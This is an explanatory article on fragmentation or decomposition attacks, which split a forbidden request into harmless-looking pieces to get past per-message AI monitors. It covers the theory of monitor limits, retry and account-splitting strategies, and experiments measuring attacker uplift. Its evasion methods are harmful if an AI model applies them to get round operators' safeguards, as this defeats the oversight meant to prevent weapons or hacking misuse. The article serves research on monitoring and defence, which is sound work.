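# Fragmentation attacks on AI output monitors, and the defenses that look beyond single messages

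## What fragmentation attacks are and why single-message filters miss them

A fragmentation attack gets forbidden help from an AI service in pieces. Each piece looks harmless on its own and passes inspection, and the attacker joins the pieces later, often where the service cannot observe it. These services run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and their operators forbid some uses, such as help with weapons or with breaking into computers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that most operators enforce these rules by judging only the current request. When an attacker spreads a forbidden task over many requests, each request gives such a check very little evidence of the attack.

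### How a service guards its model

Developers first train the model to refuse harmful requests. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, call this layer brittle because people have found many ways to get harmful content out of models trained this way. So operators add an external monitor, a separate program (often another AI model) that reads the traffic and can block it.

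Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its monitors classifiers. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a less capable model handled requests that the classifiers linked to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards made it possible to offer that version to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos.

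OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar stack of defenses for the Astra model: trained refusals, then classifiers, then offline detection, which looks for abuse after the fact. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But better refusal training only helps with requests that should be refused, and a fragmentation attack may contain no such requests.

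A filter can check the request before the model answers or the answer before the user receives it. Anthropic at first ran a separate classifier on each and has since moved to an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request that led to it. A per-message monitor is a filter that evaluates one request or one answer without the surrounding history.

### Two averages and a salary

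Suppose a company's personnel assistant may give average salaries but never an individual's. A user asks for the average salary in a department of ten and gets 50,000. The user then asks for the average without one colleague and gets 48,000. The ten salaries total 500,000 and the other nine total 432,000, so the colleague earns 68,000.

Neither answer breaks the rule, and even a more accurate filter would be correct to pass both, because the salary appears in no message. Honest users might also ask these questions. A budget planner may want the department's average, and someone else may leave out the manager to see what the rest of the team earns. Such a question is called a matched benign request, meaning an ordinary user's request for the same piece of help that an attacker needs. Sun and colleagues attribute the whole difficulty to these requests. Blocking one may hurt an honest user,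 allowing it may give an attacker a piece, and a filter can't tell which kind of user is asking from that request alone.

Researchers call it a decomposition attack when the attacker splits a harmful task into subtasks that are each acceptable on their own. Pramod and colleagues define it as a series of sub-requests that together accomplish a harmful goal although no single one does. Sun and colleagues also require that the service refuse the task when asked for it outright, that a per-message check allow each subtask, and that the attacker's own model be unable to do the task without the service.

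Without that last condition, the idea would be trivial, because anyone who already knows a secret can spell it out with letters that a chatbot supplies. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), an early formal statement of the problem, concedes that the attacker has to know how the pieces fit together, and that this knowledge is sometimes most of what there was to learn. The important measure is uplift, meaning how much better an attacker does with the service's help than without it.

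In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) tested fragmentation attacks against a filter called Llama Guard 3. They started with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that the filter flagged as unsafe. An attacking model then approached each question through smaller ones, while the filter checked every request and answer. An attack typically took six exchanges. The filter raised an average of 0.03 to 0.34 flags per attack, depending on the attacking model and the subject, so most attacks raised none. Llama Guard 3 is a small filter from 2024, and a current one might catch more of the clumsier pieces, but other pieces would still contain nothing for it to flag.

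Some researchers now select for such pieces. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, split into an average of six subtasks each. To check that the subtasks looked benign, the team gave each one to three guard models, which are filters that label text safe or unsafe. The models saw each subtask without the parent task or the neighboring subtasks, as a per-message monitor would.

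The defender has one advantage because the attacker needs every piece. The attack success rate is the share of attempted harmful tasks for which the attacker obtains every piece. The median attack in the data that Pramod and colleagues use has seven pieces. A filter that blocked one request in ten at random would stop slightly more than half of seven-piece attacks at the first try, because 0.9 to the seventh power is about 0.48. But it would also block a tenth of everybody else's requests, and the attacker could ask again. A falling attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a monitor works unless one also knows how the monitor treated matched benign requests.

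### Where the pieces come together

Reassembly is the step that joins the pieces, and the place where it happens decides what evidence the service holds.

Sometimes the model itself combines the fragments within a conversation. Anthropic describes reconstruction attacks, which break harmful information into segments that appear benign and then reassemble them. An AI agent, a model that runs in a loop and uses tools such as email or a web browser, can also carry out a user's innocent-looking steps in sequence without recognizing what they accomplish together. In both cases the transcript contains the whole attack, so a monitor that reads enough of the transcript might detect it.

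Reassembly can also happen in a second model or on the attacker's own machine. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) studied how work can be split between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that does not. They argue that many malicious tasks mix parts that are hard but harmless with parts that are malicious but easy. The capable model does the hard parts and the weaker model does the rest, so the capable model never produces a malicious output and nobody has to defeat its safety training. A person can also join the pieces by hand, as with the salaries. In that case the service has only the separate requests, and if they arrive through separate accounts, it may have no sign that they belong together.

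A third route is through training. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) examines attackers who train an openly available model on a guarded model's harmless answers from a field next to the forbidden one. The answers give the open model general skill rather than parts of the forbidden result, and once trained, it works without the guarded service. A monitor could read every request and still find that they add up to nothing forbidden. Volume may be the better clue. The classifiers on Fable 5 also cover what Anthropic calls distillation, large-scale attempts to extract a model's capabilities to train another.

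### Jailbreaks, escalation and disguise

An ordinary jailbreak gets the model to produce something it should have refused, so one answer is enough to judge whether it worked. Glukhov and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from an attack by what they call an inferential adversary, who gathers enough permitted answers to infer what they want to know. Such an attack can partly succeed, so the paper measures success by comparing the attacking model's confidence in the correct answer before and after the attack. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that the attacker doesn't need to trick the model, because each sub-request is benign.

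Gradual escalation can be confused with fragmentation because it also runs over many messages. The user starts with mild questions and moves in small steps toward a forbidden one. The conversation ends in an answer that breaks the rules, so a per-message monitor has a chance to catch it, whereas a decomposition attack can succeed without any such answer. The two categories overlap when the model reassembles the fragments itself, because forbidden content can then appear at the end. Anthropic accordingly discusses reconstruction as a form of jailbreak.

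Splitting a text leaves only part of its content in each message, whereas encoding or translating it keeps all the content in a different form. A cake recipe in Morse code is still the whole recipe for anyone who reads Morse, but the first half in plain English is only half a recipe. Glukhov and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that content survives any reversible transformation for a recipient who can undo it. A monitor can therefore learn more about an encoded message by decoding it or by reading the request that set up the code. Studying a single fragment more closely doesn't help, because the rest of the recipe is elsewhere. Attackers can also combine splitting with encoding or translation.

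### Recall, false positives and rarity

Recall is the share of attacks that a monitor catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests or conversations that it flags. A monitor can reach perfect recall by flagging everything, so recall is only useful when reported with the false positive rate.

An operator can't judge how far to trust a flag from recall and false positive rate alone, because that also depends on how common attacks are. If a million conversations include 100 attacks, a monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 80 of them but also flags about 10,000 harmless conversations. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations would be an attack. Perfect recall would add only 20 true flags. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% instead would help far more, because only about 500 false flags would remain and roughly one flag in seven would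 be real.

Rates that low do exist. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries for its newer classifiers. That rate is per query, though, and a conversation with many queries has more chances to be flagged. Benchmarks tend to allow higher rates. Pramod and colleagues report recall at a false positive rate of up to 10%, which would permit about 100,000 false flags in the same million conversations. They have a good reason to fix the rate in advance, since misuse is rare in the world but common in a benchmark, and a score that depends on the mix would mislead. Still, high recall at 10% is little evidence of how well the monitor would work at 0.05%.

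False flags are a problem even when no human reviews them, because they can block harmless requests. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, and Anthropic acknowledged that they sometimes caught harmless requests. In a later post, Anthropic says its classifiers block a band of benign and low-risk requests out of caution, which it calls a "safety margin", and that it made this band wider for Fable 5 than for other models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that by August the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives.

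An average can hide who bears this cost. Sun and colleagues therefore keep two rates apart, the share of matched benign requests that a monitor blocks and the share of unrelated background requests. The overall rate is their average, weighted by how common each kind of request is:

overall rate = *p* × (rate on matched requests) + (1 − *p*) × (rate on background requests)

where *p* is the share of harmless requests that ask for something an attacker could also use. Suppose *p* is 2%, and a monitor blocks 20% of the matched requests and 0.5% of the others. The overall rate comes to 0.89%, which looks tolerable, while one in five requests for the sensitive kind of help fails. In a medical or security setting those requests may come from the people with the best reasons to ask.

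### Message, conversation, many accounts

Monitors differ in how much of the record they read. A per-message monitor reads the least, only one message at a time. In the salary example it passes both questions, which is correct when each is judged alone.

A conversation-level monitor judges each new step using the whole conversation so far, so it sees both averages and can subtract one from the other. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* argues for this scope, reasoning that current safety training detects harm only in the immediate prompt and does not reason about long-range intent. Its proposed monitor evaluates the sub-requests cumulatively as they arrive. An attacker can get around such a monitor by opening a second conversation. OpenAI reports that for Astra it improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations and expanded the context of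 its monitoring for users it considers high-risk.

If two employees each ask for one average and then share the answers, only a cross-account monitor could connect the questions. Such a monitor keeps a memory of many users' requests and looks for related ones. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes monitoring that goes beyond single prompts and individual accounts. One of its tools, hierarchical summarization, summarizes each interaction and then summarizes the summaries, looking for behavior that seems to break the rules only in aggregate. Anthropic explains elsewhere that its ordinary classifiers are not enough for this because they reduce each interaction to a single number, which loses patterns across interactions. Wider monitoring also means keeping more of what users write. Since the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic has required 30-day retention of all traffic on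 its models of that class, including traffic from business customers. One of its stated reasons is to defend against attacks that operate across many requests.

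## Theory: what no monitor can tell from requests alone

In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues asked what a filter on a language model could achieve in principle. They treated a filter as a rule that passes a text unchanged if it belongs to a permitted set, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text, such as a refusal. An operator can define the permitted set by form (no words from a given list) or, as many filters do, by meaning (no instructions for illegal acts).

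Filters that judge meaning also have limits. A filter that must decide what a piece of code would do when run is limited by Rice's theorem, a result of computability theory, which implies that no algorithm can answer such a question correctly for every possible program. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, or to real answers, which have finite length. The paper acknowledges this and adds an argument that covers answers of limited length. If a filter can't know which disguises the recipient can undo, any harmless-looking answer could be a forbidden one in disguise, so a consistent filter would have to permit everything or nothing.

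Other researchers have since sharpened these results. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved that, for a model that can produce any text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. But the proof puts no lower bound on the average error, so a filter may be wrong about infinitely many texts and still do well on the ones people request. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) constructed models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones, assuming that nobody can solve certain cryptographic puzzles quickly. They acknowledge that these models may behave in contrived ways, so the result is a warning about filters in general but doesn't measure how well the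 ones in use perform.

### Mosaic prompts

All of these limits concern a single text. The part of the 2023 paper that matters for fragmentation is its argument about what Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompts. They start from the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on its parts and on the structure that joins them. A user who knows the structure of a forbidden text can request the parts in separate conversations. Each part passes the filter because it belongs to the permitted set, whether the operator defined that set by form or by meaning.

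The paper notes that Isaac Asimov had already found this gap in his fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. In his example, several robots each perform an act that looks innocent to them, and together they poison someone.

Even if a filter allows only two different outputs, a user could in principle recover any text over enough conversations, provided that the model follows instructions perfectly and no filter blocks the instructions themselves. This result doesn't estimate how much an attacker would gain, and according to the paper, the practical risk would have to be assessed case by case.

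The argument wouldn't apply if an operator allowed only pre-approved inputs and outputs and checked every combination in advance. But the model would then work like a large lookup table, and the number of combinations could make the checking impractical. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that filtering is a security problem that better machine learning alone won't solve. Computer security specialists often face problems that have no complete solution, and they manage them with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

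In *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, Hu and Wang (2026) formalize the limit on single-message filters as an "observability boundary." If attack fragments are statistically close to ordinary traffic, no detector that reads one fragment at a time can flag them much more often than it flags ordinary messages.

A monitor that reads both questions in the salary example can refuse the second one. The 2023 paper barely considered monitors that read more than one message, and its assertion that they would still be vulnerable to mosaic prompts is too strong as a general claim. Whether reading more messages helps depends on which requests the monitor can connect and how much its guesses harm honest users.

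### Measuring what an attacker learns

To put a number on that cost, one needs a measure of partial success. The 2024 paper by Glukhov and colleagues builds one from the inferential adversary's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question. With *p*₀ for the confidence before the attack and *p*₁ for the confidence afterwards, the paper defines impermissible information leakage as

leakage = *p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

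The logarithm measures how much the attacker's confidence grew, and the factor in front weights that growth by the final confidence. Going from 10% to 90% and going from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold increases, but with natural logarithms the leakage is about 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. This fits the intuition that an attacker who is still 99% unsure has learned little of use.

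A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the paper averages the leakage over all the answers the model might give to a series of *k* questions. It counts only forbidden conclusions, because the operator has no reason to object if the answers make an attacker confident of something harmless. A standard measure such as mutual information would include that harmless gain.

A defense satisfies the (*k*, ε) censorship condition if this expected leakage is at most ε for every choice of *k* questions and every attacker in a specified collection. The condition covers a collection of attackers because they differ in what they already believe.

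Checking every possible series of questions quickly becomes infeasible. Glukhov and colleagues therefore ask what a limit on single answers would guarantee for a whole series. They assume the defense can't use earlier questions and answers, because the attacker can ask each question in a separate conversation. If no single answer leaks more than ε, then *k* answers leak at most *k* × ε plus extra terms for the dependence between the answers.

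The salary example shows why those terms matter. Either average alone reveals little about the colleague's pay, but together they reveal it exactly. Nearly all of this leak comes from the dependence that the salary creates between the two averages. When the answers are independent given what the attacker is trying to learn, the extra terms are zero and the total leakage is the sum of what the individual answers leak. Even then, an operator who wants to keep the total over ten questions at ε can let each answer leak only ε/10.

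### What a limit on leakage costs

The simplest defense that meets the condition withholds answers at random. Glukhov and colleagues adapt it from a method for protecting people who answer sensitive surveys. The user receives the model's answer with probability *t* and an empty reply otherwise. To keep the leakage of a single answer within ε, the operator sets *t* to ε divided by the leakage of the most revealing answer.

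Suppose the most revealing answer leaks 1 unit, the operator tolerates 0.5 units over ten questions, and the extra terms are zero. Each answer may then leak 0.05 units, so the service can reply only 5% of the time. An honest user who asks a question covered by the defense loses 95% of the model's usefulness.

That defense is crude, and a more refined one might discriminate better, so Glukhov and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much an honest user can benefit under any defense that keeps the leakage of single answers within ε. They measure the benefit by how much an answer teaches the user. It can't exceed the sum of ε, how much of the honest question would remain open to somebody who already knew the answer to the forbidden one, and how much the reply teaches an attacker about permitted conclusions. A user whose question has little to do with anything forbidden may lose nothing,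 but one who needs nearly the same knowledge as the attacker can't learn much more than the attacker is allowed to.

The paper compares this with the history of data privacy. Data holders once believed they could protect people by deleting names from a dataset, until researchers identified individuals by combining the remaining attributes. Differential privacy, a mathematical framework from 2006, addresses this by adding controlled noise so that no one person's data has much influence on a result.

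The salary assistant could do the same by adding a random error of up to 500 to every average. The budget planner's figure of 50,000 would then be off by at most 1%. But the user who wants the colleague's salary has to multiply one average by ten and the other by nine before subtracting. This multiplies the errors too, so the estimate can be wrong by as much as 9,500. If the user can repeat the questions and each answer gets a new random error, the errors average out, so the guarantee has to account for the number of questions.

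Language models are harder to protect in this way. A slightly wrong average is still useful, but a technical explanation with a random mistake may be worthless or dangerous to an honest reader. Applying the theory also requires inputs that no operator has: a full list of forbidden questions, the range of beliefs that attackers start with, and the leakage of the worst possible answer. The theory shows that protection makes a model less useful to honest users wherever their needs overlap with those of malicious users, but an operator couldn't use it to calculate how much less.

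### The group that the service can observe and the group that pools answers

Sun and colleagues derive exact figures by making a simplifying assumption: an attack succeeds if the attacker gets every piece of a task and fails otherwise. They then distinguish two ways of grouping requests.

A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect, for example through an account, timing or network data. An access coalition is the party that holds a set of answers. One attacker with five unconnected accounts is a single coalition spread over five linkable groups. Conversely, several unrelated people can appear to the service as one user. The service observes the linkable groups, but whether anyone gets all the pieces depends on the coalitions.

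Sun and colleagues imagine an ideal defender to find out what no defender can do. It has the full history of requests, correct labels for the linkable groups and unlimited computing power. It can also know exactly which piece each request would supply. The only thing it doesn't know is who will pool the answers. A real monitor that works from the same record can do no better, so any limit on the ideal defender also applies to the real monitor.

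The argument for such a limit compares two possible worlds. Suppose one account asks the personnel assistant for the department's average salary, and another asks for the average without one colleague. In the first world, one person runs both accounts and works out the colleague's salary from the two averages. In the second, the accounts belong to a budget planner and a team leader who never share the answers. The wording, order, timing and account details are the same in both worlds, so a monitor makes the same decisions. This holds even for a monitor that decides partly at random, because one can suppose that it draws the same random numbers in both. If it releases both answers, the colleague's salary leaks in the first world but not in the second.

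More analysis of the same record doesn't help. The service might draft an answer before deciding, summarize the traffic, inspect the model's internal activity or retrain the monitor on what it has read. Sun and colleagues prove that all such signals are identical in both worlds, because the service computes them from identical records. The proof doesn't cover information from elsewhere, such as a verified identity or a trusted report of what somebody did with the answers.

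The two-worlds argument shows only that one record fits two worlds, and one of those worlds may be far more likely. If two new accounts ask complementary questions a minute apart, the same person may well be behind both. In the model, the ideal defender can use every correlation of this kind, so the argument by itself rules out certainty but not a good defense.

To guarantee safety under every explanation consistent with the record, an operator would have to block at least one request from every set that would complete a task if somebody pooled the answers. The operator also has to decide on each request as it arrives, which means blocking more of them. In one replay, a monitor with exact knowledge of the pieces blocked 22.35% of 2,167 matched benign requests, while a planner who knew all the requests in advance could have blocked only 17.12%.

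### The price of stopping one attempt

The first theorem of Sun and colleagues gives the best odds an operator can get against an attacker when the record contains no clue about who is attacking. It assumes that the attacker gets one try at each piece and has no other way to complete the task, and that no two tasks share a piece. Its most important assumption is that the attacker's request for a piece is equally likely to be any of the requests for that piece.

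Let *B* be the number of honest requests that the operator expects to block by mistake during an attack. To find *D*, take the piece of each protected task that honest users request least often, and add up those numbers of requests. Then the lowest attack success rate that any defense can reach is

success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

Suppose a single task needs three pieces, which honest users request 10, 20 and 40 times. Blocking any one piece stops the attack, and blocking the piece with 10 honest requests affects the fewest honest users' requests, so *D* is 10. The operator receives eleven requests for that piece, ten of them honest, and cannot distinguish the attacker's from the rest. Any rule will therefore block an average of ten honest requests for each time it blocks the attacker. If the operator allows an average of one false block, it can stop the attack only one time in ten, so the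 attacker still succeeds 90% of the time. Allowing five false blocks would reduce the attacker's success rate to 50%, and allowing ten would reduce it to zero. Blocking one of the other pieces instead would require two or four times as many false blocks.

To achieve this, the operator secretly tosses a weighted coin once for the whole attack and, depending on the result, either refuses every request for the least popular piece or lets everything through. If there are several tasks, the same toss decides for all of them. Adding a second task whose least popular piece has 30 honest requests raises *D* to 40, and one false block then leaves the attacker with a 97.5% chance of success.

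These figures already assume a defender that understands the requests perfectly, so better understanding would not improve them. They depend on how many honest people want the piece of the task that the fewest honest people want. If no honest person wants that piece, the operator can refuse it without turning away any honest users, and the attack fails. The theorem therefore limits defenders only on tasks in which every piece has ordinary uses.

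### When honest users are recognizable

A monitor may still be able to distinguish attackers from honest users if the honest users return. Suppose people repeatedly ask for a certain kind of help from accounts the service knows, and an attacker asks from a new account. The monitor can then allow the known accounts and block the new one without any information about the attacker's plan.

Sun and colleagues calculated how much this matters on a dataset they built from 91 programming tasks with a forbidden purpose, which need 365 pieces in all, and 11,393 matched honest requests. Each piece has between 10 and 53 matched requests. Taking the piece with the fewest from each task gives a *D* of 1,998, which is 17.54% of the honest requests. When every user looks new, the ideal defender has to block that share to bring attack success to zero. Stopping only a quarter of the tasks would mean blocking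 2.23%, because the defender can start with the tasks that require blocking the fewest honest requests.

When honest users recur in recognizable groups, preventing any attack from succeeding entails a loss of only about 0.80%. The two cases differ only in the grouping, since the requests and the defender's understanding of them are the same.

Real traffic presumably lies between those two cases. The researchers also sampled groupings in which honest requests fell at random into a limited number of groups. They applied a simple rule that blocks the first request for a chosen piece from any group new to the service. When the rule blocked 1% of matched benign requests, the median attack success rate was 80.24%, and the middle 90% of groupings ranged from about 36% to 91%.

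These figures should be read as worked examples. The researchers assigned the attacker's role evenly among the requests for each piece, so the theorem's central assumption holds by construction, and the close match between replay and formula mainly confirms the arithmetic. The tasks and the matched requests are synthetic. Sun and colleagues note that public chat datasets do not reliably link accounts or show who pools answers. Nobody outside the companies can tell from such data whether a real service is closer to 0.80% or to 17.54%.

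### Retries

An attacker whose request fails can ask again, perhaps in other words or from another account. So can an honest user. The second theorem of Sun and colleagues allows up to *R* attempts at each piece. It measures the cost to honest users by β, the share of their requests that the monitor blocks, retries included. In place of *D* it uses *d*, the share of honest demand that goes to the cheapest pieces. In the example with 10, 20 and 40 requests, *d* is 10/70, or about 0.14. The lowest possible attack success rate becomes

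success = max(0, 1 − β / (*d* × (*R* − (*R* − 1) × β)))

With *d* = 0.05 and β = 1%, an attacker who gets one attempt succeeds 80% of the time. With five attempts, the bracket equals 4.96 and the success rate rises to about 96%. To deny someone a piece permanently, the monitor must block all five attempts. Honest users whom it refuses by mistake also try five times, and each refusal counts against the budget.

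The table shows the formula's results for three values of *d*, with 1% of honest requests blocked in each case. The lowest value is for the dataset with recognizable honest users, and the highest is for the same dataset when every user looks new.

| Attempts per piece | Success, *d* = 0.008 | Success, *d* = 0.05 | Success, *d* = 0.175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 80% | 94% |
| 2 | 37% | 90% | 97% |
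| 5 | 75% | 96% | 99% |
| 16 | 92% | 99% | over 99% |

The drop in protection is largest in the favorable case, where a defense that stops every attack on the first attempt lets more than a third through on the second.

But part of this effect comes from counting blocked requests. An operator might care more about honest users who never get an answer. If *f* is the share of honest users who fail at every attempt, the limit is max(0, 1 − *f*/*d*), which doesn't depend on the number of attempts. With *d* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.01, the attacker succeeds 80% of the time. The monitor's policy is the same under both counts. Which count is fairer depends on whether five refusals are five times as bad for an honest user as one.

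Retries help the attacker in a more basic way when the monitor is inconsistent. The best policy in the theorem blocks either every attempt at a piece or none, so retrying gains the attacker nothing. But a real monitor may block one version of a request and pass another. If a task has three pieces, and the attacker's best way of asking for each has a 50% chance of getting through, one attempt per piece gets all three 12.5% of the time. Five independent attempts per piece raise that to 91%.

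The attacker also learns from refusals. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, an attacker that always used the same approach had a median success rate of 47.2%. One that adjusted its approach with a standard trial-and-error algorithm reached 99.4%, even though it learned only whether each request had passed. The operator can't learn from refusals in the same way, because it can't tell whether a blocked request came from an attacker or an honest user. To withstand unlimited retries, the monitor has to refuse at least one piece every time, however the attacker asks for it. If honest and malicious requests look alike, the monitor will also refuse that piece to honest users.

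### How much depends on the assumptions

The pessimistic results hold only if attack requests and honest requests are interchangeable, attackers can retry without penalty, and the service has no evidence beyond its own traffic. Each of these assumptions can fail in practice, and how much the defender gains depends heavily on which one does.

Interchangeability is the most demanding of them. It requires that nothing in the visible history make one request for a piece more suspicious than another. Attackers can do much to bring this about by choosing the wording, the order and the account, but they can't control how honest users behave. If most people who need a sensitive kind of help keep using the same accounts, a new account becomes more suspicious, and the loss from stopping every first attempt in the dataset falls from 17.54% to 0.80%. The gain is smaller if honest newcomers are common,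 and smaller still if an attacker can cheaply acquire an account that looks established.

A related assumption is that different tasks share no pieces. This overstates the loss from blocking, because one block can disrupt every forbidden task that needs the same piece. Sun and colleagues found that when 80% of pieces were shared, the loss from stopping every task fell from 17.54% to 13.41%. The assumption that the attacker has no other route to the result understates the loss. If there is a second way to complete the task, blocking the piece of the first that causes the least loss may achieve nothing.

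Discouraging retries helps much more when honest users are recognizable. In the table, going from five attempts to one lowers attack success from 75% to zero in that case, but only from 99% to 94% when every user looks new. A charge or delay after each refusal is therefore most useful to a service that already knows its regular users, though it also affects honest users whom the monitor blocked by mistake. It has to apply to each person, because a limit per account does little if a new account comes with a new set of attempts.

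A monitor could do much better with information from outside the requests. Sun and colleagues include a reference defender that sees the same requests as the ideal defender and understands them equally well, but also knows who pools the answers. It lets each coalition collect pieces and blocks only the piece that would complete a forbidden task, so it stops every attack and never blocks an honest user. The missed attacks and blocked honest users in the theorems therefore result entirely from not knowing where the answers go.

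No real service has that knowledge, but some kinds of evidence would be relevant. The researchers list reliable links between accounts, payment records, reputation, credentials that protect privacy, and trusted information about what happened to an answer after it was given. Identity checks are also relevant because they make it harder for one person to pose as many. Instead of trying to find the coalition, an operator can limit what its members can do with the answers, for instance by running code only in a restricted environment or by releasing certain help only to authorized users. All of these measures make access harder for some honest people, and attackers will try to evade them. The theorems don't quantify the lost access or the evasion, and they don't establish how well an imperfect signal would work.

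## Controlled experiments: how much the joined pieces help an attacker

Sun and colleagues count an attack as successful once the attacker has every piece, but only an experiment can show whether the pieces let somebody do what they couldn't do before. Most of the experiments so far pair two language models. A strong model with safety training represents the guarded service, and a weak model that refuses little or nothing represents the attacker. The weak model asks the strong one harmless-looking questions and uses the answers to attempt a forbidden task.

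### Tasks that one model refuses and the other fails

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, a revised version of *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, define uplift as a difference between two success rates:

uplift = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak)

where *r*(attack) is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and *r*(weak) is the share that the weak model completes alone.

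Uplift depends heavily on the choice of tasks. If the weak model can already do 60 tasks out of 100, an attack that completes 70 has a success rate of 70% but an uplift of only 10 points, and the maximum possible uplift is 40. So the tasks have to be too hard for the weak model to do alone. Many older safety tests are too easy. Brown and colleagues tested a range of models on parts of HarmBench, a common set of harmful requests, and most of the models scored above 80% with a simple jailbreak.

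The strong model also has to refuse the tasks when asked outright. Otherwise the attacker has no reason to split them, and the experiment doesn't test the safeguards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a standard set of questions on hazardous knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues used WMDP for their 2024 attacks, so those attacks show what a filter misses but not that an attacker would need to evade the filter. Finally, a strong model without safety training must be able to do the tasks, or its answers couldn't help anyone.

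A useful control is to have the weak model answer its own questions. If it does equally well, the benefit comes from working in steps, not from the strong model.

### The first pairs of models

Jones and colleagues ran early experiments of this kind in 2024. In one, the models had to produce working code with a deliberate flaw, across 300 examples. Working alone, Llama 2 70B, an open model, succeeded 2.0% of the time, or 3.3% when it worked through the task in steps. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest guarded model in the test, never succeeded, because it nearly always refused. Together, the two models succeeded 42.7% of the time.

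Other pairs gained less. With help from Opus, Mistral 7B's success rate rose from 24.3% to 49.7%, Mixtral 8x7B's from 25.3% to 31.3%, and Llama 2 13B's from zero to 4.0%. Mistral and Mixtral could already do about a quarter of the tasks alone, so the tasks only partly met the condition of being too hard for the weak model.

In the code experiment, a person had decided in advance how to divide the work. In another experiment, with 130 script-writing tasks, the weak model had to come up with the harmless questions itself. Mixtral completed 10.8% of the tasks alone and 21.5% with Opus, while Mistral 7B went from 2.3% to 5.4%. These smaller gains may mean that finding a good division is a large part of the difficulty, although the tasks also differed.

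Claude 3 Opus wrote the tasks for both experiments, and GPT-4 judged whether the code would work. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that security experts would have been better judges, but there were 12,000 outputs to grade. For a third experiment, on image generators, the researchers graded the images themselves without knowing which system had produced each one. In one group of 100 prompts, the better generator alone succeeded on 2% and the pair succeeded on 30%. The advantage of combining models therefore doesn't depend entirely on GPT-4's judgment.

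According to Brown and colleagues, later models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o don't refuse the example tasks, so the tasks are unsuitable for measuring uplift against those models.

### Questions that meet both conditions

Brown and colleagues built test sets called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. They used GPT-4.1 to generate thousands of candidate questions and kept a question only if several capable models agreed on the answer, Claude refused to answer it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five attempts. About 1% passed, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions in biology and 15 in cybersecurity.

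The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B as the weak model. The table shows the percentage of biology questions answered correctly when the attacker asked the strong model directly, used the most successful of four jailbreaks, or split the question with the team's improved method.

| Strong model | Direct request | Best jailbreak | Split question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
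| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |

Splitting outperformed jailbreaks by the widest margin against GPT-5, the model that most consistently refused direct requests. Against the most permissive models, jailbreaks worked better. If this pattern holds, making a model more resistant to jailbreaks makes splitting relatively more attractive to attackers.

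The difference between 1.3% and 50.6% shows how well splitting gets around GPT-5's refusals, but it overstates the uplift. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, and Qwen scored between 28% and 33% when it answered its own questions, so GPT-5's help added roughly 17 to 23 points. With only 50 questions, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance. The answer key also rests on agreement among models, which could share a mistake.

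Many of the smaller questions did not look harmless enough for the models to answer. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%. A more skillful attacker might get more of them answered.

Brown and colleagues also checked whether splitting makes models better at hard questions. On WMDP questions, which the strong model answers willingly, splitting produced lower scores than asking directly. Splitting helps when it gets answers that the strong model would otherwise withhold.

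### How much the splitter has to know

Glukhov and colleagues conceded in 2023 that knowing how the pieces fit together can be most of what there is to learn. In that case, the people able to use the strong model's help would be those who need it least, and the scores would overstate what real attackers gain.

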